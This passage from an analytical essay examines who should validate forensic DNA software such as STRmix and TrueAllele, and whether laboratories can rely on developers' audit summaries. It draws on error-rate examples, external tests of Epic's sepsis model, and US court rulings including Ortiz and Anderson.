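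The last column of the table shows why it matters who carried out the audit. Analysts in casework have to estimate the number of contributors, but Palm Beach and Maryland entered the true number when they measured how often STRmix supported the right conclusion. They tested wrong numbers in a separate experiment, but Jin and colleagues point out that this recorded only whether the likelihood ratios went up or down. Neither part of such a study shows how often the laboratory's analysts choose a wrong number, or how many wrong conclusions follow.

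NYC OCME did measure this in 2021. Five trained analysts examined each sample and agreed on a number, with these results for the mixtures:

| True number of contributors | Mixtures | Estimate too low | Estimate correct | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 169 | 15 | 127 | 27 |
| 3 | 90 | 9 | 75 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 37 | 43 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

The analysts were wrong about 119 of the 379 mixtures, or 31%, and underestimated the number of people in 25 of the 40 five-person samples. Because the figures are for a consensus, they do not show how much individual analysts differ.

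The laboratory then compared the mixtures with their actual contributors. When the number of contributors to a five-person mixture was underestimated, 54 of 125 comparisons gave a likelihood ratio below 1, which wrongly favours exclusion. None of the 25 comparisons with the correct number did. The four-person mixtures are a better test because they had more comparisons with the correct number. Of these mixtures' comparisons, 54 of 144 were wrong after an underestimate and 6 of 172 were wrong after a correct count.

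The wrong number probably did not cause all of this difference. Analysts tend to miss people who left very little DNA, and so little DNA gives the software little information about those people whatever number the analyst enters. Some of the errors would also never reach a jury as exclusions, because New York treats ratios down to 0.001 as uninformative. Even so, a validation that used only true numbers would have missed many errors that occur when New York's own staff use the program.

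A developer can run the same experiment with its own employees, but the results describe only how those employees perform. The main uncertainty about Colorado is whether this happened there. Its report contains estimated numbers, which is more realistic than Palm Beach's or Maryland's approach. But if ESR's staff made the estimates, they reveal little about analysts in Colorado, who may have different training and follow different protocols. Jin and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot settle it, because the evidence does not show who made the estimates.

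The comparison also counts against a simple rule that the laboratory must run the study. Jin and colleagues point to no sign that a developer ran the Palm Beach or Maryland tests, yet those tests left out the analysts' estimates. The two oldest reports, in which ESR's role appears largest, included them. Testing by the laboratory's staff is useful only if it includes the decisions they make in casework.

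This applies to catching errors as well as making them. In another of New York's 2021 experiments, the laboratory deliberately overloaded 34 single-person samples with DNA. For five samples, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of zero for the person the DNA came from, and three more runs failed. The laboratory wrote that trained analysts would recognise such results and should dilute and rerun the sample. That is plausible, since the pairings of alleles looked wrong, but as Jin and colleagues observe, the laboratory did not test whether analysts would notice. It could have mixed these results with ordinary ones and asked its analysts to pick them out. A developer could not have run that test for New York without the laboratory's analysts.

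### TrueAllele's pooled list of studies

The evidence on TrueAllele differs in that it comes from the developer itself, Cybergenetics, in a 2023 statement of compliance with Standard 018. For each clause on the content of internal validation (4.1.3 to 4.1.6), Cybergenetics begins its answer with "These studies have been conducted" and refers to its list of more than 40 studies.

The company sorts the list by subject, not by laboratory. Seven of the studies, for example, cover wrong numbers of contributors. A reader can tell that someone has investigated this problem with TrueAllele, but not whether a given laboratory has. The company applies one account of compliance to every TrueAllele laboratory. This is reasonable for a clause about developmental validation, because every customer can use the same developmental study. But clause 4.1.3 requires samples that represent each laboratory's own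 casework, and a study in one county cannot provide those for a laboratory in another.

Cybergenetics says that every laboratory also runs an internal validation and documents it. If so, each laboratory may well have what clause 4.1.3 requires in its own files. But this is the developer's description of what its customers do, and a court or an assessor would need the laboratory's report to confirm it.

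"Internal" also doesn't necessarily mean that the laboratory worked alone. The list includes a 2011 validation for Suffolk County, New York, that names both Cybergenetics and the county crime laboratory. A later list from Cybergenetics (2024) credits a 2016 Georgia validation jointly to the company and the state's forensic biology unit, but credits a Beaufort County validation from the same year only to the sheriff's office. As with the FBI's STRmix paper, the names show that the developer took part, but not who entered the inputs. Still, a laboratory that names its partner gives a defence expert a much clearer reason to ask what the developer did than an unexplained copyright notice does.

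### The Texas implementation record

It is easier to establish who did the work when the laboratory keeps complete records and a named officer has approved them. Eleven laboratories of the Texas Department of Public Safety adopted Standard 018 on 30 October 2023, but the Texas Forensic Science Commission lists two provisions on records and approval as not fully implemented until 10 May 2025. These are clause 5, on the technical leader's approval, and the Annex A note on clause 4.5, which covers validation records and the summary of the developer's sample types. The stated reason for the delay was that implementation was expected to take more than six months.

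The entry is not evidence that a developer carried out validation in Texas or that the testing was poor. It does not specify which part of the annex note was outstanding, and the laboratories may already have had most of the documents. They also deserve some credit for declaring the gap, since, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, the laboratories maintain this information themselves. But for more than 18 months they counted as partial implementers of the standard while reporting that they did not yet meet its provisions on keeping and approving the evidence. During that time, a defence expert could not assume that the file would show who had run a validation.

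## Whether a laboratory can rely on a developer's audit summary

A laboratory might run few validation tests of its own and cite the developer's instead. Suppose the developer supplies an audit summary, a short account of an audit's methods and results without the full data, and the summary gives a low error rate. If the laboratory uses this figure to support its own conclusion instead of repeating the tests, it is relying on the developer's audit. Jin and colleagues ask whether reviewing such a summary would count as "validating" the software under Standard 018. A technical leader who thinks it would must still decide whether the summary is good enough evidence to act on.

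### The argument for reliance

The argument has four premises:

1. The laboratory will use the same software that the developer tested.
2. The developer tested it well.
3. The summary reports the tests accurately.
4. The laboratory's samples and analysts resemble those in the tests.

If all four premises are true, the developer's error rate should be a good estimate of the laboratory's, and testing again would add little. People rely on the manufacturer's tests for most equipment they buy, usually without trouble. But the argument depends on every premise, and the developer cannot vouch for the last one.

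The claim that the software is the same everywhere is most convincing for the code. If two laboratories install the same version, a mistake in a formula affects both, and one thorough check is worth more than dozens of shallow ones. *DNA Commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics* (Coble, Buckleton and colleagues, 2016), an international expert group's recommendations on validating such software, assigns that check to the developer. It says the goal of a laboratory's internal validation is "not to repeat developmental validation". It also recommends that developers validate each version separately, because a change to one part of a program can disturb another. A good result for an earlier version is therefore weaker evidence about the current one.

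The mathematical model carries over too, because whether a likelihood ratio follows from a set of assumptions doesn't depend on the laboratory. But the assumptions may describe one laboratory's data better than another's. For example, ESR fitted STRmix's peak-height settings to New York's data, and a laboratory with different instruments would need different values. The two laboratories would then run identical code with different settings, and tests with one set of values would be only indirect evidence about the other.

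A laboratory can't rely on a developer's audit summary for results that depend on its own equipment, staff judgement and mix of cases. Coble and colleagues recommend that a laboratory test the software on data it has generated with the reagents, instruments and analysis software it uses in casework. If it sometimes varies its process to detect fainter DNA, it should also test profiles produced that way. New York's analysts often miscounted the contributors to a sample, and no developer's summary could show how often another laboratory's analysts would do the same.

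### What a short account can leave out

Readers can't easily judge from a summary whether the developer tested well, because they see only what the writer thought worth including. Even much longer documents can omit what readers need. All five laboratory reports that Jin and colleagues examined described the samples in their main tests as "varying" in the amount of DNA, the contributors' proportions and the alleles they shared. Some gave a range for the amount of DNA but not for the proportions. New York's 2016 report described the ratios for non-contributors as very low or zero. Its graphs showed several that wrongly favoured inclusion, but it did not list the exact values.

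Laboratories had published these reports as their own, so the problem isn't limited to developers. It means an accurate summary may still be uninformative. For example, a developer could truthfully state that it tested "four-person mixtures with varying proportions" even if nearly all the contributors in the study left plenty of DNA.

Coble and colleagues want developers to go well beyond a summary by using public data sets or disclosing their own, and by reporting how often the software gave true contributors a ratio below 1 and non-contributors a ratio above 1. With the data, a laboratory can rerun the developer's tests and check whether it gets the same results. John Buckleton, who co-wrote the recommendations, belongs to the STRmix team, so the request does not come only from outsiders. Standard 018 requires a list of sample types, which is far less than Coble and colleagues ask for.

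### Four ways to use a developer's work

Between accepting a summary and ignoring the developer there are intermediate arrangements, and they provide different evidence.

| What the laboratory does | What it can learn | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the developer's summary | Which sample types the developer tested, and the overall results | Whether the analysis was sound, and everything local |
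| Checks the developer's full data | Whether the results follow from the data, and how errors differ between sample types | Local equipment, staff and mix of cases |
| Produces its own data and has the developer analyse them | How the software handles profiles from the laboratory's equipment | The analysts' judgement, if the developer's staff choose the inputs |
| Runs the whole test | How the software, equipment and analysts perform together | Errors too rare to appear in a small study |

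Checking the full data takes statistical skill but no laboratory work. It can reveal mistakes that a reader could not find from a summary, such as the missing data points found in New York's settings document in 2019.

The Colorado memo brings to mind an arrangement in which the developer analyses the laboratory's data. Coble and colleagues would permit something close to this, since they define internal validation as studies "performed either within a laboratory or outsourced to a third party entity". They do not say whether the developer, a first party in ISO/IEC's terms, could be that entity. They also recommend in-house data, so even an outsourced study should start from samples that the laboratory has processed itself.

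This arrangement would be much more informative if the laboratory's analysts estimated the number of contributors to each sample and recorded their answers before sending the files. The developer's staff would then run the software with those numbers and calculate the error rates. The laboratory would avoid most of the computing and statistical work, and the results would reflect its analysts' miscounts. The results would still not show whether the analysts can spot an implausible result.

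Running the whole test provides the most evidence, but it provides less if the laboratory enters the true number of contributors, as Palm Beach and Maryland did in their main tests.

### Same software, different samples

An accurate summary can mislead even when the developer has tested well. Suppose that in every laboratory, a program misses 2% of true contributors in easy samples and 10% in hard ones. A miss is a likelihood ratio that wrongly favours exclusion. Suppose also that each sample contributes one comparison, and that the developer tests mostly easy samples while the laboratory's casework consists mostly of hard ones.

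| | Easy samples | Hard samples | Overall rate of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% |
| Laboratory's casework | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6% |

The developer truthfully reports a miss rate of 3.6%. A laboratory that adopts this figure expects 36 misses in 1,000 comparisons and gets 76. The difference comes entirely from the mix of samples, since the code is the same, the developer has made no mistake, and the laboratory's analysts are as good as the developer's.

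If the summary gives separate rates for easy and hard samples, a laboratory that knows its own mix can calculate the 7.6% itself, which is a strong reason to ask for results by sample type. But the calculation is correct only if the developer's rates also hold at the laboratory. If the laboratory's analysts miscount contributors more often than the developer's staff did, and this raises the rate for hard samples from 10% to 14%, the overall rate becomes 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 14%, or 10.4%. The laboratory could not learn this from the developer's numbers. The categories may also hide differences, because one laboratory's "hard" four-person mixtures may contain much less DNA than another's.

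### Why small local studies need the developer's data

The example might suggest that a laboratory should ignore the developer's figures and trust its own. Most laboratories can't produce enough data for that. Jin and colleagues report that Maryland's main tests included 17 five-person mixtures. Suppose a laboratory tested 17 such samples and found no errors. If the true error rate is p and the samples are independent, the chance of 17 correct results in a row is (1 − p)^17. This falls to 5% when p is about 16%. The laboratory could therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that its error rate was below about 16%. (Maryland did find errors in its tests, so the clean result is hypothetical.)

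Counting each contributor separately, the 17 five-person mixtures provide 85 comparisons with true contributors. If all 85 were independent, the upper bound would fall to about 3.5%. But contributors to the same mixture share its chemistry and the estimate of how many people contributed, so one bad estimate can spoil several comparisons. The real upper bound lies somewhere between 3.5% and the figure based on 17 mixtures.

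In the invented example, a laboratory with a true miss rate of 7.6% would see no misses in 17 samples about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 3.6% would see none about half the time. A clean result would therefore hardly help a technical leader tell which rate their laboratory had. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, a laboratory would need 299 samples without a miss for each type of sample the claim covered.

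A developer can collect data from many laboratories, which makes its study larger than one a single laboratory could run. The larger study is better for detecting rare errors and comparing sample types, and a laboratory that refused to use it would lose good evidence.

A small local study may be enough to show that the developer's error rate does not apply to the laboratory, even if it has far too few samples to confirm that rate. Suppose the developer reports a 2% error rate for a certain type of sample, and the laboratory finds three errors in 17 samples. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of three or more errors would be less than half a percent. Something is probably different about the laboratory's equipment, staff or samples, and the laboratory should find out what before using the software on casework.

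### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine offers a real-world test of relying on a developer's published figures, because outside researchers have repeatedly checked them. Epic Systems sells US hospitals electronic health record software with models that predict patient outcomes. In 2018 it released a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites.

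*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

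In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that read only the headline figure would have had an accurate measure of how well the tool predicted sepsis as defined by billing codes, but not the information its doctors needed.

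The model's performance also depended on the mix of patients. A later study of nine hospitals found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the same model. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. These real results resemble the invented DNA example.

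Outside tests did not always contradict Epic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for earlier evaluations of the first version, so the best result matched the top of Epic's range. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 22 outside studies of Epic's models. These are the five models for which they could calculate an average:

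| What the Epic model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of a hospital patient | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for its deterioration model almost exactly matched the average result, but individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, and the lowest came from a study of only 500 patients, all with COVID-19. Even a hospital that trusted the average could not have known where in that range its own result would fall. The low averages are also imperfect evidence against Epic, because some studies covered narrow groups, such as cancer patients, for whom a general model might be expected to do worse.

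Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The second version outperformed the first at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own range was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time a hospital that relied on the developer's headline figure would have had a roughly accurate estimate of the AUROC.

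The hospital would still have needed local data to use the model well. The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and the hospital has to choose the score that alerts staff. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert had to go off at 14 in Michigan but at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Even with suitable thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

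Another difference came from the speed of blood tests. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. The number of patients without a usable score therefore depends partly on how quickly a hospital's staff draw and process blood, which the developer cannot know.

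The new version also makes it harder to assume that everyone uses the same software. All four health systems had adjusted the model with their own historical data before using it, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could not say how it would perform unadjusted. The hospitals were also already acting on its alerts, which could make the model look more accurate than it is, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that later count towards a diagnosis of sepsis.

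Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided that problem by testing the model on patients for almost six months without showing its scores to doctors. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic supplied the model's design and the health system trained it on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. In the test, the model's AUROC over the same 198,494 encounters was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers applied.

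The results also show that easy cases can raise a model's overall score. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, its AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. A ward doctor could learn little about the model's accuracy on ward patients from a summary that gave only the overall figure. The silent test also could not show how doctors would respond to the scores, because the doctors never saw them.

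### Deployers without the staff or data to test

Mass General Brigham has its own digital health researchers and records from nine hospitals. Many deployers have neither, and a rule requiring each to run its own tests might keep useful software from the places that most need help.

Surveys suggest that the difference in capacity is real. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals. Among those that used predictive models, 66% said they had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 53% said they had done so for bias. About a third did not test most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after putting them into use. The hospitals were describing their own practices, only about half of those invited took part, and "tested"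 could mean anything from a full study to a quick look at a few records.

According to a University of Minnesota summary of an analysis of 2023 data, hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models also did more local testing than hospitals that used other companies' models.

A shortage of statisticians is a good reason for a hospital to divide the audit work, but a poor reason to skip the local part, because its patients may still differ from those in the developer's data. If anything, a small rural hospital is likely to differ more, since most development data comes from large institutions.

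The developer can greatly reduce the work of local testing. Coble and colleagues want developers to provide instructions for validating and configuring their software that laboratories can base their own plans on. They also propose a public collection of DNA profiles, run by a neutral organisation, so that laboratories can test the software on difficult mixtures they would struggle to prepare. These profiles would come from other laboratories' instruments, so they could supplement a laboratory's own samples but not replace them. A hospital can run a silent test on incoming patients without special samples, though someone still has to analyse the results.

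A laboratory can also limit its use of the software to the types of mixture it has tested. If it has the staff to test two-person and three-person mixtures but not five-person ones, it can send the untested types elsewhere, although some cases will then wait longer. A laboratory that cannot manage even a small study has a more serious problem, since it may also lack anyone who would recognise a wrong answer in casework.

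### The laboratory's own interest in approval

Another weakness of local testing is that the laboratory usually wants the software to pass. By the time it runs an internal validation, it has probably paid for the program, trained its analysts and promised police and prosecutors faster results. A failed validation would embarrass the people who chose the software, who may also be the ones testing it.

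The wording of the published reports gives some reason for concern. Jin and colleagues found that New York's 2016 report described false support for non-contributors as "not a failure of STRmix", and that its 2021 report called some errors "not unexpected". None of the five reports described any observed failure as unacceptable.

A non-contributor may share many alleles with a real contributor by chance, and even a perfect program will then sometimes favour inclusion. Some false inclusions are therefore not software faults, but they are still errors from the defendant's point of view, and the laboratory has to decide how many it can accept.

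A laboratory can also work out in advance how many non-contributors to expect with high likelihood ratios. If the program's model is right, the ratios of unrelated non-contributors average 1. At most one in 1,000 of them can then be expected to get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, because a larger share would push the average above 1. If the laboratory writes this limit into its plan, it can test whether its results really were "not unexpected", which it can't do by applying the phrase only after seeing them.

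The developer also wants the software to pass, so the laboratory's conflict of interest is a better reason to constrain how the laboratory tests than to hand the testing to the developer. The laboratory can set its limits before seeing any results, have its analysts work without knowing the true answers, and publish the data so that others can check its conclusions. These steps don't remove the temptation to choose easy samples, so its test plan should also explain how the test samples compare with recent casework.

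### When reliance is justified

A laboratory can reasonably rely on the developer for the correctness of the code and the mathematics if it uses the version the developer tested and the developer has disclosed enough for someone else to check the work. It doesn't need to repeat every calculation, but it should run some of the developer's test data on its own installation and confirm that it gets the same answers.

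A laboratory needs more evidence before it relies on a developer's error rates. The developer should give results separately for each type of sample, with the number of samples, the number of errors and the definition of an error. The laboratory should compare these samples with its own casework and recalculate the overall rate for its own mix of samples. If it cannot tell what the developer tested, it cannot make this comparison and should not use the developer's overall rate.

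The laboratory also needs its own study, even if it is small, using samples processed on its equipment and analysts making the decisions they would make in a real case. If the results are compatible with the developer's, the laboratory can use the developer's larger study to say more about rare errors than its own data would allow. If they conflict, the laboratory should restrict its use of the software until it has found the cause. It should not average the two sets of results, because its own data are more direct evidence about its work.

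The laboratory has to check these conditions again after a software update, a change of instruments or chemistry, or a shift in the kinds of sample police submit. Coble and colleagues recommend that developers notify users of faults and updates, but only the laboratory will know when its analysts or cases have changed.

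## How courts have treated laboratory and developer studies

When prosecutors offer a DNA result, the judge also has to decide whose tests to rely on, at an admissibility hearing where lawyers question the experts without the jury. US federal courts and many states apply *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision with five main factors: whether scientists can test the method and have done so, whether it has passed peer review, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. The side offering the evidence must show that the evidence is more likely than not to be reliable.

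None of the factors concerns who did the testing. In the main decisions on DNA software, judges have wanted testing by whoever ran the program in the case, but they have rarely objected when the developer wrote the published studies.

### Samples outside the laboratory's tested range

In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), Judge Gonzalo Curiel, a federal judge in California, excluded a STRmix result from a handgun. The San Diego police laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors. Its analyst estimated that the sample had five and obtained a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Francisco Ortiz. The defence argued that there were probably at least six contributors, a number for which neither the laboratory nor the developer had validated STRmix.

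The defence expert, Dan Krane, saw twelve peaks at several markers, which would mean at least six people if all were real alleles. The analyst attributed two of the peaks to measurement artefacts. But the sample held only 450 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, less than the recommended 500, and each run through the instrument used up about 15% of it, so some alleles may have gone undetected. The people in the car also included a mother and daughter, whose shared alleles could hide a contributor, and nobody had told the analyst about them.

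Validation data from both the laboratory and the developer helped the defence. In the laboratory's 2016 study, its analyst miscounted the contributors to 45% of the five-person mixtures. In a 2018 study that STRmix's developers compiled from 31 laboratories, analysts miscounted the contributors to 64% of five-person mixtures and every six-person mixture, always by undercounting.

Prosecutors replied that undercounting the contributors to a mixture makes STRmix's results conservative and so rarely implicates an innocent person. The developers' study supported them, because only overcounting had produced false inclusions in its three-person and four-person mixtures. But the San Diego laboratory had obtained several false inclusions after undercounting the contributors to five-person mixtures. The highest ratio among them was 539, far below 542 million, so the prosecutors had a reasonable point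 about the size of such errors. Curiel nevertheless refused to extrapolate to six-person mixtures, which nobody had validated, and noted that the laboratory's manual classed them as unsuitable for comparison. The laboratory's study was useful because it contradicted the pattern in the developers' larger study.

Curiel also drew on *United States v. Williams*, a 2019 case about a program called Bullet. The laboratory had validated it for four contributors but not five, and the judge was not satisfied that the sample had only four. Rerunning the program with five contributors lowered the likelihood ratio substantially.

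In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a regional crime laboratory had found DNA from four people on a gun and estimated that Kenneth Lewis contributed 56% of it and the smallest contributor 6%. The DNA was plentiful and of good quality, and the likelihood ratio for Lewis was above one billion. The defence relied on a 2016 report by the president's science advisers, who considered the kind of software the laboratory used proven only for up to three contributors, with the person of interest supplying at least 20% of the DNA. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota still admitted the result. According to Curiel's account in *United States v. Ortiz*, the judge in *Lewis* reviewed the developers' 31-laboratory study and an FBI study and found that they established the software's validity for up to four contributors.

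Studies from outside the laboratory persuaded the judge that STRmix could handle samples with four contributors. Prosecutors in *Ortiz* pointed out that the laboratory itself had error rates of 55% to 65% in counting contributors. Curiel answered that nothing about the sample in *Lewis* had suggested an undercount.

The Minnesota court did exclude another part of the same analysis. The laboratory had reported that the landlord and police officers who scuffled with Lewis had not left DNA on the gun. A magistrate judge found that this evidence fell below STRmix's established threshold for reliability, and neither side objected.

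In *United States v. Johnston* (2025), a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. In *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, defence lawyers who support Johnston on appeal, attribute the ruling to gaps in what the particular laboratory could do and to the government's failure to give the laboratory necessary facts. Jin and colleagues likewise count it among the cases in which a sample exceeded a laboratory's operational range. But the judge also had a reason unrelated to validation. Nobody disputed that the family members' DNA was on their own comforter, so finding it there proved little.

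The government appealed. In *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society* (2025), the same lawyers argue that a relative of a true contributor can get a high likelihood ratio if the analyst assumes the unknown contributors are unrelated. In this case and in *Ortiz*, the laboratory therefore needed information about the people involved that no validation study could supply, whoever ran it.

### Published studies by developers

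A Michigan gun case, *United States v. Gissantaner*, raised the question of developers' studies more directly. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the sample contained DNA from three people, and the disputed contributor supplied about 7% of it, or 49 picograms, which is roughly the DNA in eight cells. The trial judge appointed two experts. Both thought STRmix was reliable in general, but they disagreed about whether it was reliable for this sample, and the judge excluded the result.

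In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that ruling. The court wrote that the peer-review factor "does not demand independent authorship", because anonymous reviewers provide independence. It counted more than 50 peer-reviewed articles on STRmix, at least two of them by people unconnected with its development. It also gave weight to the Michigan State Police laboratory's tests of its own copy of STRmix on prepared mixtures, and to an FBI audit confirming that the laboratory followed the field's guidelines.

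Peer review is a limited substitute for an independent test, since reviewers normally read a manuscript without running the software. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist, made this objection when she testified for the defence in a later case. The judge accepted that it might be true but replied that peer review was only one of several factors.

### When the developer runs the software itself

The later case was *United States v. Anderson* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania State Police laboratory had found a mixture of DNA on a gun but could not determine whether it included Hunter Anderson's. The laboratory sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose staff ran TrueAllele themselves and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The defence objected that the state police, unlike their Michigan counterparts, had never internally validated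 TrueAllele.

The judge called this difference "unsurprising and immaterial". The state police had not operated the program, so the judge asked only whether Cybergenetics had validated it for its own use, and concluded, "By all accounts, they did". This is a sensible reading of the purpose of internal validation, because the people whose performance mattered were the company's analysts. But it means that one company built the program, validated it twice and interpreted the evidence, and no other organisation had to check that the program worked.

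The state police instruments had still produced the data. Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, testified that TrueAllele needs no calibration because it learns what it needs from each sample. If so, differences between laboratories should matter less, and a test on mixtures prepared by the state police would have shown whether that is true. The Third Circuit did not require such a test when it upheld the ruling in *United States v. Anderson* (2026). The judges reasoned that the police laboratory had done no probabilistic genotyping and that Anderson had not challenged its chemistry.

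The trial judge also counted compliance with Standard 018 towards admission, relying on the company's compliance statement. In its reply on clause 4.7, the company said that it tests new software before distributing it. The judge wrote that this reply "seemingly satisfies" the clause and that Anderson had offered no evidence to the contrary. A judge may accept unrebutted evidence, but the prosecution had the burden of proof, and this evidence was the developer's own description of its testing.

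The Third Circuit was more cautious. It described the document as a summary of Cybergenetics' "positions regarding compliance" and left the disagreement for cross-examination. It also noted as undisputed that TrueAllele's analysts enter the number of contributors and set parameters for degraded DNA, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement.

The prosecution presented 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of those. The Third Circuit considered his authorship "of little consequence" for admissibility. The defence also cited NIST's concern that there was too little public data for an external, independent assessment of such software. The judges answered that additional outside review had never been decisive under *Daubert*.

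Some of the evidence depended less on the developer's word. In one study, Cybergenetics in Pittsburgh and a county crime laboratory in Cleveland analysed the same data on their own computers and got the same match statistics. Cybergenetics also ran the Anderson data through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar likelihood ratios. This agreement is good evidence against an error peculiar to TrueAllele's code. But if every run used the same number of contributors, it would not reveal an error in that number.

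In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit did not say how many people contributed to the DNA mixture on the gun or how much DNA it contained. It noted only that one published study had covered more complex mixtures, with DNA from up to ten people. The comparison that decided *Ortiz* therefore played little part in the decision.

| Case | Sample | Tested limits | Who ran the software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
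| *Lewis* | Four contributors; shares from 6% to 56% | Outside studies supported up to four | Regional crime laboratory | Inclusion of Lewis admitted; exclusion of others kept out |
| *Gissantaner* | Three contributors; 49 picograms from one of them | Laboratory's low-level tests, whose adequacy the defence disputed | State police laboratory | Admitted on appeal |
| *Ortiz* | Estimated at five contributors, probably six or more; 450 picograms | Five contributors | City police laboratory | Excluded |
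| *Johnston* | Comforter used by six relatives | Beyond the laboratory's capability | Forensic laboratory | Excluded; government appealed |
| *Anderson* | Mixture from several people | Published study of up to ten contributors | Developer | Admitted; upheld on appeal |

### Access to source code

Judges disagree about whether defendants may inspect the program. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant could see TrueAllele's source code and development records, under a protective order, before the hearing on its reliability. The judges thought the defence needed to examine the code independently to challenge the developer's evidence, and cited faults that outside reviewers had found in New York City's program. They did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable.

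In *Anderson* the Third Circuit refused the defence access to TrueAllele's code because the defence could test the program without it. The government had offered a computer running the program, about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory and a log of changes to the code. Testing could still miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples, and someone reading the code might find it.

The appeals judges also noted that one of Anderson's experts had reviewed the code in an earlier case but had identified no specific fault in it. But a protective order covered what the expert had seen, and Anderson had not asked the earlier court to relax it. The expert's silence is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound.

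Even in New Jersey, a demand for independent checking does not always lead a court to exclude a result. In *State v. Caneiro*, two laboratories had used different versions of STRmix. Lerer (2025), a public defender, argued in a defence brief that safety-critical software needs independent verification and validation. In an order published by New Jersey Courts in March 2025, the judge refused to exclude the results.

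### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, on machine-generated evidence, would do little to settle who should test AI systems. The federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

The published draft would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the same reliability requirements that Rule 702, the basis for *Daubert* hearings, sets for expert testimony. It does not require judges to ask who validated the system, but its explanatory note suggests considering whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to those of the case, much as Curiel did in *Ortiz*. The draft would rarely apply to DNA results, because an expert nearly always presents them and Rule 702 already covers that testimony.

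### Whether judges look behind a claim of compliance

*Ortiz* is good evidence that adversarial hearings can expose gaps in an audit. Over three days, the analyst conceded that the sample might have come from six people, and the judge learned how often the laboratory had miscounted in its own validation. An accreditation assessor who checked that the validation was on file would have had no reason to compare it with this gun. Appeals judges can also insist on a hearing. In *United States v. Jazzmon Russell* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that admitting STRmix evidence without one was not a harmless error, and noted that DNA evidence may be unreliable without proper validation.

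Jin and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite research suggesting that judges are often uncritical of forensic software, and a warning by Morrison and colleagues that a court "may not look further than the fact that a standard exists". They give the 2023 *Anderson* ruling as an example of a court counting compliance in a program's favour. Two of them testified in these cases, Adams for Anderson and Krane for Ortiz. But the *Anderson* ruling supports their concern, at least on clause 4.7, where the judge accepted the developer's assurance without asking for the underlying test records.

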